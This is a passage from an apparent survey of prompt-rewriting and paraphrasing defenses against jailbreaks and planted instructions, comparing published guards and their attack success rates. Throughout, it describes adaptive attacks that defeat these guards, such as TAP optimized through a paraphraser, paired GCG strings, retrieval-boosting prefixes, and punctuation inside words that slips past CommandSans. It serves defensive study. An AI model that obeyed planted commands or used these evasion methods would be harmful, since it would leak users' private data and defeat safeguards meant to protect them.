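| Vicuna-13B | Unaware of the guard | 92% | 24% | 20% | 6% |
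| Vicuna-13B | Attacks the defended system | 92% | 98% | 96% | 44% |

On Vicuna, paraphrasing and SmoothLLM had seemed to stop most attacks, but neither gave measurable protection once PAIR could interact with the defended system. Across the three models, PAIR succeeded more often against SmoothLLM or the paraphraser than against no defense in four of six cases. Each percentage covers only 50 requests, so these differences are only two to five requests and don't show that the guards made attacks more successful.

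These results also bear on a question Jain and colleagues had left open, whether an attacker could get past a paraphraser without its parameters. The paraphraser here was GPT-3.5, whose parameters are secret, and the attacking model was Vicuna-13B, which was weak even in 2024. Vicuna only had to find a disguise that survived rewording, which was easier because the paraphraser preserved the meaning. It did not need to make the paraphraser reproduce a nonsense string. In 2025 Google DeepMind ran its own adaptive test of paraphrasing as a defense against instructions planted in outside data.

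Using the same attack on Vicuna-13B, Ji and colleagues measured 48% success against SmoothLLM with swaps, far below Wang and colleagues' 98%. Both teams used 50 requests, but different judges. Wang and colleagues counted an answer as a jailbreak only if GPT-4 gave it the maximum harmfulness rating of 10, so a more lenient standard doesn't explain their higher figure. Both teams found that a single paraphrase gave Vicuna little protection against an informed attacker.

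Backtranslation held up best, but PAIR still succeeded 44% of the time on Vicuna, compared with 6% when the attack did not account for the guard. Wang and colleagues did not run GCG or AutoDAN against the defended system. Both attacks need the probability of a chosen answer, which is hard to define for a guard with several stages. They left stronger white-box attacks to future work.

Developers still build guards that rely on small edits to break jailbreaks. In AlcaTRAz, from September 2026, Reš and colleagues replaced SmoothLLM's random typos with one fixed rule that inserts punctuation at chosen points in the prompt. The rule, which they found by automated search, needs only one copy of the prompt. Across 33 models and 22 types of attack, it reduced the most common harmfulness score from 10 to 2 out of 10, while the average score for benign answers fell only from 8.62 to 8.35. But the attackers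 in these tests did not know about the guard, and a fixed rule lacks even the randomness of SmoothLLM.

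## Models trained to rewrite prompts, 2024 to 2026

A paraphraser that preserves a prompt's meaning leaves a harmful request harmful, so it relies on the target model to refuse it. In 2024, researchers began building guards that judge what the user wants and change the request accordingly, often with a language model trained for the task. The survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) lists screening and rewriting prompts as one of three main categories of jailbreak defense.

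A rewriting guard can either expose the harmful part of a request or remove it. Suppose someone asks, inside a long story, how to read a partner's private messages. One kind of rewriter removes the story and states the request bluntly, so that the target model refuses. SRD-GUARD does this when it passes on the most dangerous-looking version of a prompt. Another kind removes the harmful part and asks, say, how couples can talk about mistrust, so that the target model can give a safe and useful answer. The second kind depends less on the target model's refusals, but it has to judge the user's intent correctly, or a legitimate user gets an answer to a question they didn't ask.

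### Deciding which requests to rewrite

The guard in *IntentionReasoner* first writes out its reasoning about the user's intent, then gives the prompt one of four labels. If the label is "completely unharmful" or "borderline unharmful", the guard may reword the prompt to make it clearer. "Borderline harmful" covers dangerous subjects and unclear purposes. For these prompts, the guard removes the risky part and keeps any legitimate aim. It refuses "completely harmful" prompts.

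Its designers collected about 163,000 different queries from seven public datasets. DeepSeek-V3, a large language model, wrote the reasoning, label and rewrite for each one. The designers checked the labels against two existing guard models, LLaMA Guard 3 and WildGuard, and had DeepSeek-V3 redo the ones that were wrong. They then trained models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters to reproduce this output.

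A second stage used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries several outputs and training favors those that score best. This stage used 24,000 queries, including about 10,000 that the model from the first stage had mislabeled or rewritten unsafely. The score was the sum of five rewards, for correct format, correct label, a safe rewrite, a useful answer and brevity.

The usefulness reward determines how far the rewriter may move from the original question. Let *x* be the query, *x′* the rewrite and *y′* the answer to the rewrite, and let *Q* be a model that rates how well an answer fits a question. For the two unharmful labels, the reward is *Q*(*x*, *y′*), so the rewriter earns nothing by substituting an easier question. For borderline harmful queries, it is

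½ *Q*(*x*, *y′*) + ½ *Q*(*x′*, *y′*)

and half the credit comes from answering the new, safer question.

The designers tested the guard on 50 harmful requests, each disguised by five jailbreak methods. The largest version of the guard cut the average attack success rate from 74.4% to 0.4% on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from 40% to 0.8% on GPT-4o. But none of the attacks could adapt to the guard, because the designers generated the GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR prompts against an unguarded Qwen2.5-7B and reused them. For the other two methods, they used prompts the attacks' inventors had published.

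The three reused attacks also provide little evidence about rewriting, because WildGuard, which only classifies prompts, stopped all of them too. Most of the difference between WildGuard and IntentionReasoner came from ReNeLLM, an attack that rewords a request and embeds it in another task. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, ReNeLLM succeeded 22% of the time against WildGuard and 2% of the time, or once in 50 requests, against the largest IntentionReasoner.

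On six benchmarks of harmful and harmless queries, the largest version of IntentionReasoner refused practically no harmless ones, while WildGuard labeled about 20% of them harmful. The comparison favors IntentionReasoner because its designers counted an error for their own guard only if it refused a harmless query outright, not if it mistook the query for a borderline harmful one and rewrote it. They also used WildGuard to supply the safety reward during training and then to judge whether the rewrites were safe.

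The designers report that rewriting can improve answers to ordinary prompts. Qwen2.5-7B's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 36.1% to 41.3%, but its length-corrected win rate hardly changed (36.9% before, 36.5% after), so longer answers may explain the gain. DeepSeek-V3's results improved only a little or got slightly worse, and the designers recommend that developers of large models rewrite only borderline queries.

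### Replacing a picture with a caption

A vision-language model (VLM) takes pictures and text and answers in text. Developers usually build one by connecting an image encoder to a language model that already refuses harmful requests, but adding a picture weakens those refusals. In *Eyes Closed, Safety On*, Gou, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave five VLMs 1,110 harmful questions, each with a harmless picture that the question didn't depend on. Four of the five gave harmless answers only about 20% of the time. Without the pictures, all five did so nearly every time.

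Their guard, ECSO, uses this finding and needs no training:

1. The VLM answers the user as usual.
2. The same VLM judges whether its answer is harmful. If not, the user receives it.
3. Otherwise, the VLM writes a caption of the picture, focusing on what the user asked.
4. The VLM answers again from the question and the caption, without the picture, under an instruction to be harmless and ethical.

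Suppose the typed question is an innocent-looking request for the steps of an activity, and the picture contains the name of a crime in large letters. The caption repeats the name as ordinary text, which the language model has learned to refuse.

Gou and colleagues tested ECSO on MM-SafetyBench, a benchmark that puts most of the harmful content in the pictures. On generated pictures with harmful words written below them, ECSO raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's share of harmless answers from 48.8% to 86.4%. (The paper gives the starting average as 32.1%, but its individual results average 48.8%.) Gou and colleagues used eight of the benchmark's 13 categories, leaving out those where language models did poorly even without a picture. ECSO can't help much in those categories because it depends on the underlying language model, which they name as its main limitation.

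The effect on legitimate users was small. The models wrongly flagged at most 4.6% of their answers to benign questions, and LLaVA's score on MMBench, a general benchmark, fell from 64.6 to 64.2.

ECSO never changes the user's text, and it leaves the picture in place whenever the VLM classifies its own first answer as safe. An attacker who knew this would try to make the VLM classify a harmful answer as safe, perhaps with an altered picture, since the VLM still receives the picture when it checks the answer. Gou and colleagues used only fixed benchmark questions, so they did not test this.

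### Cleaning the picture, the text or both

Another option is to clean the picture with a purifier such as DiffPure, though this does nothing about attacks in the text. Zhao, Zheng and colleagues (2024) tested DiffPure alone on LLaVA-1.5-7B in *BlueSuffix*. DiffPure reduced the success rate of one attack that uses altered pictures from 75% to 45%, but AutoDAN, a text attack, succeeded 80% of the time with or without it.

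In BlueSuffix, DiffPure cleans the picture, and a language model, either GPT-4o or Llama 3 8B, rewrites the text in more detail without changing its meaning. A small GPT-2 model then appends a short suffix that hints at possible harm. Zhao and colleagues trained GPT-2 by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 when a judge found the vision-language model's answer harmless and 0 when it didn't. A penalty kept GPT-2 close to its original behavior.

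The training prompts came from BAP, an attack that combines an altered picture with reworded text. BlueSuffix reduced BAP's success rate on LLaVA from 61.0% to 4.7%. It also stopped every attempt by four other attacks on three open VLMs and Gemini 1.5 Flash. GPT-4o rated 78.0% of answers to benign prompts as accurate with the guard, compared with 81.6% without it.

The suffix matters because rewriting the text without it sometimes made a jailbreak stronger, even when DiffPure cleaned the picture. Zhao and colleagues attribute the suffix's benefit to its use of information from both picture and text, but their evidence is weak. They estimated the mutual information between the VLM's inputs and its output, which rose from 4.37 to 4.47 when they added the suffix. Mutual information measures how much the inputs reveal about the output. Adding an input never lowers it, so a useless suffix could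 have raised it too.

The BlueSuffix paper also reports an adaptive test, which few designers of trained rewriters have run. The attacker, assumed to know every component of BlueSuffix, applied BAP again to pictures and text that BlueSuffix had already cleaned. The new prompts then went through BlueSuffix a second time. The attack's success rate rose only from 4.65% to 5.64%.

This attack is weaker than it sounds because, as Zhao and colleagues describe it, the attacker starts from the guard's output but doesn't search for inputs that will still work after the guard cleans them again. BlueSuffix also relies on DiffPure, which Lee and Kim had already weakened in 2023 by attacking it with a better gradient. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that more advanced attacks might get past BlueSuffix.

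BlueSuffix processes both the picture and the text prompt, but some harmful content can pass through unchanged. The cleaned picture looks almost the same as the original, so words written in it presumably stay readable. ECSO handles those words better because it replaces the picture with a text description of its content.

### Reading the picture to rewrite the text

A harmless text and a harmless picture can also be dangerous together. For example, a sentence about embracing a new world may suggest that the user is thinking of suicide when it accompanies a photograph looking down from a rooftop. A guard that handles the text and the picture separately can miss this.

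Chen, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *VLMGuard-R1*, trained a rewriter that reads the user's text *x* and the picture *v* together and produces a new text, *x′* = *R*(*x*, *v*). The target VLM then answers from *x′* and the original picture. In the rooftop case, the rewriter might add a reminder to check on the user's wellbeing, which is more useful than a refusal.

They built the training data from about 10,000 pairs of pictures and instructions. Each pair had a safe and an unsafe answer. Where the existing datasets supplied none, GPT-4o wrote the safe answer and LLaVA-1.5-7B the unsafe one. A three-stage process then produced the rewrite:

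1. **Hindsight analysis** compares the safe and unsafe answers to identify what went wrong.
2. **Causal analysis** looks for the source of the problem in the text, in the picture and in their combination.
3. **Prompt optimization** summarizes the risk, explains why the text needs changing and rewrites it, keeping the user's purpose.

Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2-VL-7B, a small vision-language model, on the results. At run time, this model rewrites the prompt without going through the three stages.

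Chen and colleagues tested it with five VLMs on three safety benchmarks, with GPT-4o rating the safety of each answer from 0 to 10. On SIUO, a benchmark of pictures and texts that are harmful only in combination, the average safety score rose from 4.6 to 6.5. They report a 43.59% increase, which is the average of the five relative gains. On a benchmark of harmless requests, every VLM stayed within two percentage points of its original performance. However, answers to the SIUO questions sometimes became less helpful, and InternVL2.5-78B's helpfulness score fell from 63.0 to 50.6.

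In experiments with the training data, a rewriter trained with only the third stage made answers to MM-SafetyBench about as safe as the full process did, but less helpful. For generated pictures without writing, helpfulness was 39.2 with the third stage alone and 64.1 with all three. The detailed analysis therefore mainly helped the rewriter keep answers useful. Removing harmless examples from the training data lowered performance on harmless requests with InternVL2.5-38B from 94% to 73%, although answers to harmful requests became slightly safer.

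Chen and colleagues also tested ECSO, and it did much worse than in Gou and colleagues' tests. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, the safety score for pictures combining generated images and text was 4.07 without ECSO and 4.02 with it. On InternVL2.5-38B, the score rose from 6.78 to 7.53. The teams used different scoring methods and samples, so their figures aren't directly comparable, but the large gain Gou and colleagues found on LLaVA may depend on how researchers measure safety.

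VLMGuard-R1 passes the picture to the target VLM unchanged, including any alteration designed to fool that model. The rewriter can counter the alteration only by putting a warning in the text. Because the rewriter also takes the picture as input, an attacker might alter it to mislead both models. Chen and colleagues tested only fixed benchmark prompts, which can't show how well the guard would resist such an attack.

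### Learning during the attack

Each attempt by an iterative jailbreak such as PAIR helps the attacker learn what works against a guard that never changes. *Online Learning Defense against Iterative Jailbreak Attacks via Prompt Optimization* (Kaneko, Talat and Baldwin, 2025) introduces a rewriter that also learns from these attempts.

A small language model was trained to rewrite prompts in two stages before deployment. It first learned to recover the plain harmful request from a jailbreak prompt, which makes it easier for the target model to refuse. Reinforcement learning then rewarded rewrites that led the target model to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones well.

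After deployment, the rewriter uses every refusal by the target model as a sign that the prompt was harmful, and updates its parameters so that similar prompts will also lead to refusals. In the experiments, it updated after every fifth prompt and also trained on old examples to preserve its ability to handle harmless requests.

An attacker's successive prompts are often nearly identical, and training on them repeatedly could push the rewriter too far in one direction. Kaneko and colleagues therefore split each update *g* into *g*∥, the part that points the same way as recent updates, and *g*⊥, the part that is new. The rewriter applies

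*g′* = 0.01 · *g*∥ + *g*⊥

If an update would move the parameters by 3 units in the familiar direction and 1 in a new one, the rewriter reduces the first movement to 0.03 units and leaves the second unchanged. Removing this step weakened the defense more than removing any other part tested, and raised attack success on Llama 3 by 10.9 percentage points.

Kaneko and colleagues ran the attacks against the defended models, which IntentionReasoner did not do. They tried five iterative attacks, and when they tested against one, they left it out of the training data. The table gives the range of attack success rates across attacks, as judged by Llama Guard, a safety classifier. One of the five attacks needs gradients, so they could not use it on GPT-4o mini.

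| Target model | No defense | Trained rewriter, no updates | Rewriter that keeps updating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 62–73% | 40–47% | 23–33% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 78–90% | 48–58% | 32–38% |
| Llama 3 70B | 91–99% | 45–62% | 30–36% |

Updating helped in every case, but roughly a quarter to a third of attacks still succeeded. A paraphraser let through 59 to 67% of the same attacks on GPT-4o mini, and backtranslation let through 45 to 58%.

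For harmless requests, Kaneko and colleagues measured perplexity, which is lower when the model assigns a higher probability to a reference answer. It improved from 6.8 to 5.9 for GPT-4o mini. Perplexity is a limited measure of utility because it doesn't show how often the system refuses harmless requests.

The attacks were standard programs that didn't exploit the updating. The rewriter recognizes a refusal by checking for any of 208 phrases, so an evasive answer that contains none of them doesn't trigger an update. An attacker could also provoke refusals with prompts that resemble other people's legitimate requests, and so train the rewriter to block those requests. Training on old examples as well would limit this, but nobody has tested by how much. In their limitations section, Kaneko and colleagues write that they don't know how well the method would work against new kinds of jailbreak.

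*D-Judge* (June 2026) describes a model trained to rewrite the target's answers, keeping their meaning but changing how a judge model scores them. This misleads an attacker who uses such scores to choose the next prompt. *Safety Context Injection* (2026) proposes adding a structured safety report to the context alongside the user's query. Neither design is strictly a rewriting guard, since both leave the user's wording unchanged.

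### A fixed rule learned by search

AlcaTRAz uses a rule that inserts punctuation at fixed relative positions in the prompt, such as a third of the way through, without judging intent. The punctuation goes before a token, after it or on both sides. Reš and colleagues found the rule with genetic programming, a search method modeled on evolution. They started with 50 random rules, tested each on 230 prompts, combined and altered the best ones, and repeated this for 105 generations.

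The search scored each rule by

−Σ *J* − 0.01 · Σ (relative increase in prompt length)

where *J* is a judge model's rating, from 0 to 10, of how fully the answer satisfies the harmful request. The score has no term for harmless prompts. Reš and colleagues relied on limits to the amount of inserted punctuation to keep those usable, and checked the effect afterwards. Benign answers hardly suffered, but the team measured this only on short, factual questions.

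Across the 33 models and 22 types of attack, the average harmfulness score fell from 6.65 to 4.48. The share of seriously harmful answers, those scoring 8 to 10, fell from 49.8% to 26.9%. The rule worked worst against an attack that finds its prompts by random search, where the median score was still 8.

Reš and colleagues write that they claim no robustness against adaptive or optimization-based attacks. They also note that they never compared their rule with random punctuation, so they haven't shown that learning the rule was necessary. The same judge model guided the search and scored the final tests, so the rule may score well partly because of that judge's quirks.

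The paper prints the rule, so an attacker's task is fairly simple. The attacker can apply the rule to every candidate prompt on a private computer and keep the ones that work on a freely downloadable model. A successful prompt would keep working on that model until the developer replaced the rule.

### Prompt rewriting in OpenAI's image generators

OpenAI has used prompt rewriting in a widely available product, the image generator DALL·E 3. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card*, released with the model in October 2023, explains that ChatGPT rewrites the user's text before DALL·E 3 receives it, partly to get better pictures and partly to make the prompt comply with OpenAI's rules. For example, ChatGPT removes the names of public figures. OpenAI combined these "prompt transformations" with classifiers that refuse some prompts and with lists of blocked terms.

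According to The Decoder's *Prompt transformation makes ChatGPT OpenAI's covert moderator for DALL-E 3*, ChatGPT rewrote prompts that seemed to break the rules by accident and blocked blatant violations. IntentionReasoner similarly separates borderline requests from completely harmful ones.

The Decoder's *DALL-E 3's system prompt reveals OpenAI's rules for generative image AI* reports that users could get the rewriting instructions by asking for them, and that different accounts received the same text. One instruction was to replace the name of any artist who had lived in the last 100 years with a description of the artist's style.

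Microsoft offered DALL·E 3 through its Azure cloud service with similar rewriting. An earlier version of Microsoft's documentation page *Prompt transformation* lists the rewriting's safety aims, which include steering the generator away from public figures, copyrighted characters, and sexual or violent content. The newer version adds that customers can't turn the rewriting off. The service returns the rewritten prompt, which lets legitimate users see what changed but also shows attackers exactly how the guard altered each attempt. With most rewriting guards, attackers have to infer this from the target model's answer.

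DALL·E 3 was a separate model, but OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) describes a newer image generator built into GPT-4o itself. In April 2026, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0* outlined the safety measures for a later generator. Classifiers block harmful text requests and uploaded pictures, and a final check examines the generated picture before the user sees it. The outline doesn't mention rewriting prompts. ChatGPT may still reword prompts for these generators, but OpenAI now emphasizes blocking harmful inputs and checking the output.

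### How researchers tested these guards

The table compares the six guards from research papers. Where a paper gives no ASR, it shows the closest measure.

| Guard | What it changes | Attacks in the main tests | Did any attack optimize through the guard? | Best reported result | Effect on legitimate requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECSO (Gou and colleagues) | Picture becomes a caption if the VLM flags its own answer | Fixed benchmark prompts | No | 4.6–13.6% harmful answers on LLaVA, depending on the kind of picture | MMBench score 64.6 to 64.2 on LLaVA |
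| BlueSuffix (Zhao and colleagues) | Picture and text, plus an added suffix | Six, prepared without the guard | Partly: BAP rerun on cleaned prompts, 5.6% ASR | 0% ASR for four attacks, 0.3–9.4% for BAP | Accurate answers 81.6% to 78.0% |
| VLMGuard-R1 (Chen and colleagues) | Text only, after reading the picture | Fixed benchmark prompts | No | No ASR; average safety on SIUO 4.6 to 6.5 out of 10 | Between 2 points lower and 1 point higher |
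| *IntentionReasoner* | Text, with refusal of the worst prompts | Five, with reused prompts | No | 0.4% average ASR | Almost no refusals; length-corrected win rate 36.9% to 36.5% |
| Online-learning rewriter (Kaneko and colleagues) | Text, with continual updates | Five iterative attacks | Yes, but none exploited the updating | 23% ASR | Perplexity 6.8 to 5.9 on GPT-4o mini (improved) |
| AlcaTRAz (Reš and colleagues) | Punctuation added to the text | 22, with fixed prompts | No | No ASR; 26.9% of answers scored 8–10 for harm | Benign score 8.62 to 8.35 |

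IntentionReasoner has a much lower ASR than the online-learning rewriter, but the table can't show which guard is stronger. IntentionReasoner's 0.4% comes from prompts written before the guard was in place, while the attackers behind the rewriter's 23% could see how the defended system responded and try again. The target models and harmful requests also differed. Running PAIR directly against IntentionReasoner, as Wang, Bai and colleagues did with backtranslation, would be a simple first step toward a fair comparison.

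## Paraphrasers and sanitizers under adaptive attack, 2025 to 2026

In May 2025, Shi and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a test in which automated attacks were optimized against Gemini 2.0 Flash with a paraphraser in place. Most designers of trained rewriters had skipped this kind of test. The paraphraser, a second language model, reworded text from outside sources before Gemini read it but left the user's own request unchanged.

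### Paraphrasing in front of Gemini 2.0

In the test, a user asks Gemini to summarize a meeting invitation that an attacker has written. The user's passport number appears earlier in the conversation. The attacker wants Gemini to copy that number into the description of the shared calendar event. An attack succeeds only if Gemini calls the calendar function with the right number, so printing the call as text does not count.

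The researchers invented 2,000 conversations, each with its own passport number, and split them into training, validation and test sets. They improved the attacks' planted text using small batches of training conversations, then measured success on conversations that had not been used to improve it.

They used three attacks:

- **Actor Critic** has one model propose planted text. Gemini returns the probability that it will make the function call the attacker wants, and a critic model suggests improvements.
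- **Beam Search** starts with a plainly worded command and adds random tokens to the end, keeping those that raise the same probability.
- **TAP**, short for tree of attacks with pruning, has a model write and revise the text in ordinary language. It needs no probabilities. It counts how many edits separate Gemini's actual reply from the desired function call and develops the texts that come closest.

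The researchers first ran each attack against Gemini alone, then tested the results with the paraphraser added. They then reran the attacks with the paraphraser in place from the start. The table gives the share of test conversations in which the best planted text stole the passport number.

| Attack | No defense | Paraphrasing, attack prepared without it | Paraphrasing, attack optimized through it |
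|---|---|---|---|
| Actor Critic | 96.8% | 53.0% | 31.2% |
| Beam Search | 98.6% | 17.6% | 4.8% |
| TAP | 100.0% | 77.4% | 95.2% |

Paraphrasing worked very well against Beam Search, but it reduced TAP's success by less than five percentage points, and a real attacker can choose which method to use. TAP found its best text with 1,080 queries to Gemini. The team estimated that a highly successful text against the undefended model cost less than $10 to produce.

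Beam Search did badly because its strings of random tokens have no meaning for a paraphraser to preserve. Without the string, only the plain command remains. The search also gets little feedback on which tokens to choose, since adding a token changes little if the paraphraser then drops it.

TAP's text works because it gives Gemini an instruction and a reason to follow it, and a good paraphraser preserves both. TAP optimized through the paraphraser, so it could select wordings that still worked after paraphrasing. PAIR had beaten a paraphraser in front of Vicuna in much the same way a year earlier.

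Actor Critic also writes in ordinary language, yet its success rate fell. One plausible reason is that it relies on Gemini's probabilities, which Shi and colleagues found to be a poor guide to whether an attack succeeds. Extra spaces or different quotation marks can lower the score of a reply that would still count as a successful attack. In another experiment, the probability correlated little with success. A paraphraser probably makes the probabilities noisier still, whereas TAP evaluates the reply itself.

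### When knowing the defense seems to hurt

Shi and colleagues found that attacks adapted to a defense did worse than unadapted ones in eight of the 24 combinations of attack and defense they tested, including two of the three with paraphrasing. Knowledge of a defense cannot itself make an attacker weaker, because the attacker can always reuse text prepared without it. The team suspects an effect like obfuscated gradients, in which the defended system gives the search a noisy or uneven signal.

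In the Actor Critic test, the attack succeeded only 31.2% of the time, while text prepared against Gemini alone succeeded 53.0% of the time through the paraphraser. The attack had clearly missed more effective texts. Athalye and colleagues had recommended a similar comparison for image defenses.

The fair figure for an informed attacker is therefore the higher of the two, which is 53.0% for Actor Critic, 17.6% for Beam Search and 95.2% for TAP. Even these are lower bounds, since a better search could raise them.

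The same correction matters for other defenses in the test. A classifier that examined the retrieved text and Gemini's reply let through at most 14.8% of attacks adapted to it, but 68.2% of those that Actor Critic had prepared without it. Two defenses worked well against both kinds of attack. A warning placed after the retrieved text kept every attack's success rate to 10.8% or less, and a classifier that saw only the user's request and Gemini's reply kept it to 3.0% or less. Shi and colleagues think such defenses probably benefit from the simple task, since the user wants a summary and the attacker wants something obviously different.

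Luck also affects individual figures. In the tests without a defense, each attack produced fewer than 20 planted texts, and the researchers reported the best one. The best text from a second run could easily have been somewhat better or worse, though that is unlikely to account for TAP's 95.2%.

### What paraphrasing costs

Shi and colleagues had earlier tested paraphrasing on Gemini 1.5 in a similar task that used email instead of a calendar, with attacks prepared without the defense. On Gemini 1.5 Pro, the larger version, paraphrasing cut Actor Critic's success rate from 98.2% to zero, Beam Search's from 99.4% to 0.8% and TAP's from 87.8% to 36.4%. The team rated the defense effective. On Gemini 2.0, paraphrasing stopped far fewer attacks, even those not adapted to it. The tasks differ, but the researchers concluded that every new model needs fresh tests.

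Among the Gemini models, they measured utility only on version 1.5. The model summarized 1,000 harmless spam emails in response to ten prompts, and an automated rater scored the summaries for quality. When the emails were paraphrased first, the average score rose from 0.287 to 0.305 on Gemini 1.5 Flash and from 0.297 to 0.316 on Pro. In a separate test on Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google, it rose from 0.146 to 0.176. These gains are small compared with the variation between summaries.

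This is a favorable result, but summarizing spam is an easy case for a paraphraser. A summary can still work without an order number or the exact wording of a contract clause, but a request to pay an invoice fails if such details are lost. Shi and colleagues expected a larger loss with complicated, detailed prompts and noted that their data may not include enough of them.

Paraphrasing also adds a delay because the paraphraser has to finish before the main model can start, whereas a classifier can run alongside the main model and discard the model's answer if necessary. A smaller paraphraser would need less compute but might lose more details. A paraphraser that is stricter than the model it protects can also cause problems by refusing to reword a text.

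### Attacking with the paraphraser's parameters

Random tokens can get through a paraphraser if the attacker has its parameters. Jain and colleagues proposed a two-stage attack of this kind in 2023 but tried only the second stage, on one example. Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) developed the idea into a complete attack in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*. They tested eight defenses, including paraphrasing, on two small agents (language models that can use tools such as email or a payment service) built on Vicuna-7B and Llama 3 8B.

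One attack used GCG to find a string that makes the agent obey the planted command, and a second string that makes the paraphraser copy the command and the first string instead of rewording them.

The researchers used 100 test cases from InjecAgent, a benchmark of planted commands. In half, the command caused direct harm, such as making a payment. In the other half, it told the agent to collect private data and send it to the attacker.

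| Agent | Plain command, no defense | String prepared without the paraphraser, then paraphrased | Strings optimized through the paraphraser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 56% | 53% | 79% |
| Llama 3 8B | 9% | 8% | 54% |

As the middle column shows, paraphrasing removed the benefit of an unadapted string, so the attack succeeded about as often as a plain command would have without any defense. For Vicuna, that was still more than half the time, because the paraphraser preserved the command. Adapted strings did much better than plain commands.

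All eight defenses failed more than half the time against adapted attacks, but the attacker in these tests had large advantages. Zhan and colleagues gave the attacker full access to the agent, the defense and the detailed prompts. They also optimized a separate string for each test case, so the attacker knew what the user would ask. In the Gemini test, by contrast, one planted text had to work across many unseen conversations. The Llama agent was harder to attack through the paraphraser, and the string used against it was 150 tokens long, compared with 40 for Vicuna.

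Longer documents may make such attacks harder too. In a test of 16 cases from AgentDojo, a benchmark with much longer contexts, adapted strings succeeded 31% of the time against one defense and 44% against another. That test did not include paraphrasing, and Zhan and colleagues did not measure how any of the defenses affected ordinary use.

Together, the two studies suggest that hiding a paraphraser's parameters helps against random tokens, although the models and tasks differ. Beam Search, which used only Gemini's output probabilities, got little through the paraphraser, while the two-stage attack used the paraphraser's parameters and got many nonsense strings through. Hiding the parameters did nothing to stop TAP, which doesn't need them.

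### Paraphrasing the user's search

A developer can also paraphrase the user's query rather than the outside text, which makes sense when an assistant searches a large collection of documents. An embedding model turns the query and each document into a list of numbers, and the assistant reads the documents whose numbers are most similar to the query's. A planted command works only if the search retrieves the document containing it, and a document with an ordinary planted command rarely ranks high enough to be read.

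Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, showed how an attacker can solve this problem with about ten extra tokens. Their attack looks for a short prefix *x* that maximizes

sim(*E*(*q*), *E*(*x* + *d*))

where *q* is the expected query, *d* is the planted command, *E* is the embedding model and sim measures how similar two embeddings are. The attack tries a batch of random prefixes, keeps the best, and makes their tokens more likely in the next batch. It needs only the ordinary paid interface to the embedding model, and with OpenAI's models it cost as little as $0.21 per query.

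Rewording *q* might spoil this match, so the researchers tested each attack on five paraphrases of the query. The planted document still appeared among the top five results more than 90% of the time on eight of 11 document collections, but the rate fell to about 44% on a collection about COVID-19.

The researchers then replaced *E*(*q*) in the formula with the average embedding of several paraphrases and tested the resulting attack on different paraphrases. EOT uses the same idea when it averages over an image defense's random choices. They report that this change restored the attack on all 11 collections. On MSMARCO, a large collection of web passages, the planted document reached the top five 69.8% of the time without a defense, 67.9% with paraphrasing and 79.1% after the attacker adapted.

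After a planted email appears in the search results, the agent must still obey its command, and Chang and colleagues did not test whether agents did so when the developer paraphrased the query. In their other experiments, however, agents often reworded the user's question before searching, much as a paraphrasing defense would. The planted emails still almost always reached the top five results, even though the rewording was sometimes drastic. The attack depends on the query's meaning, so it has the same advantage over a paraphraser as TAP does.

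### Tagging instructions one token at a time

A sanitizer has a narrower task than a paraphraser because it only has to remove planted commands. *CommandSans* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2025) presents a sanitizer based on the principle that data should not contain instructions for a computer to execute.

CommandSans is a small language model that labels each token in a document as part of an instruction to an AI system or not. The software then deletes the tokens labeled as instructions. If an email contains the sentence "Please send your application to my office" and a later command for the reader's AI email assistant to forward bank statements, CommandSans should delete only the command to the assistant.

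To train the model, Das and colleagues had GPT-4 mark the instructions in 4,000 ordinary texts from two public datasets. None of the texts contained attacks. They manually checked 100 samples per run and found that GPT-4 had mislabeled fewer than 5% on average.

GPT-4 could serve as the sanitizer, but a model that follows instructions can also follow the attacker's. When tested, GPT-4 followed a planted instruction to skip certain passages and returned the malicious command unchanged. The smaller model used instead can still make mistakes, but it cannot follow instructions, so an attacker cannot simply order it to make one.

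The main test used AgentDojo, which has 97 tasks such as managing email or booking travel. CommandSans* is a second version, trained on more than 5,000 additional texts, with random characters and formatting tags inserted to make it harder to fool.

| Agent | Attack success: no defense | CommandSans | CommandSans* | Tasks completed without an attack: no defense | CommandSans | CommandSans* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
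| GPT-4o | 34.7% | 5.8% | 3.5% | 69.1% | 74.2% | 77.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.0% | 1.2% | 0.7% | 88.7% | 84.5% | 84.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.0% | 2.5% | 0.8% | 79.4% | 68.0% | 74.2% |

These are strong results. A detector that blocked suspicious documents entirely stopped every attack, but agents using it completed fewer than 10% of their tasks. Under attack, GPT-4o completed 63.0% of its tasks with CommandSans and 46.9% without it. The drop in performance in ordinary use varied more than the researchers' summary suggests, since Gemini lost 11 percentage points with the first version and five with the second.

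CommandSans's results on BIPIA, another benchmark of planted commands, depended on the type of document. It cut attack success from 68.5% to 5.5% on questions about emails, but only from 35.5% to 35.0% on questions about computer code. Das and colleagues found that it had removed the commands from the code questions but left the malicious code that came with them. CommandSans*, which had extra training, did worse on BIPIA than the first version, with an overall attack success rate of 26.5% compared with 13.8%.

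### Human attackers against CommandSans

Benchmark attacks do not adapt, so Das and colleagues also invited expert attackers to try to beat the first version of CommandSans. The attackers had the source code and a full description of the agent, but not the trained model's parameters. They could place one email in a user's inbox. The user then asked the agent to summarize emails about the bank UBS. The attackers tried to make the agent send that summary to an outsider or send someone a specific malicious message.

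After each attempt, the attackers saw which parts of their email CommandSans had removed and what the agent had done. They could also switch the defense off to see whether an attack worked without it. This is more feedback than a real attacker would normally get.

With CommandSans, 2.82% of the attackers' 360 submissions succeeded, or about ten, compared with 34.37% without a defense. The agent completed the user's task in 99.72% of cases. This is one of the best results for any rewriting guard, given that CommandSans is a small model that attackers could study in detail.

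The attackers found two methods that worked. The first was to put punctuation inside important words, which split them into tokens that CommandSans did not recognize but the agent could still read. The second, used in only one successful submission, was to present the attacker's goal as a set of compliance rules from a third party, with no direct instruction to the agent.

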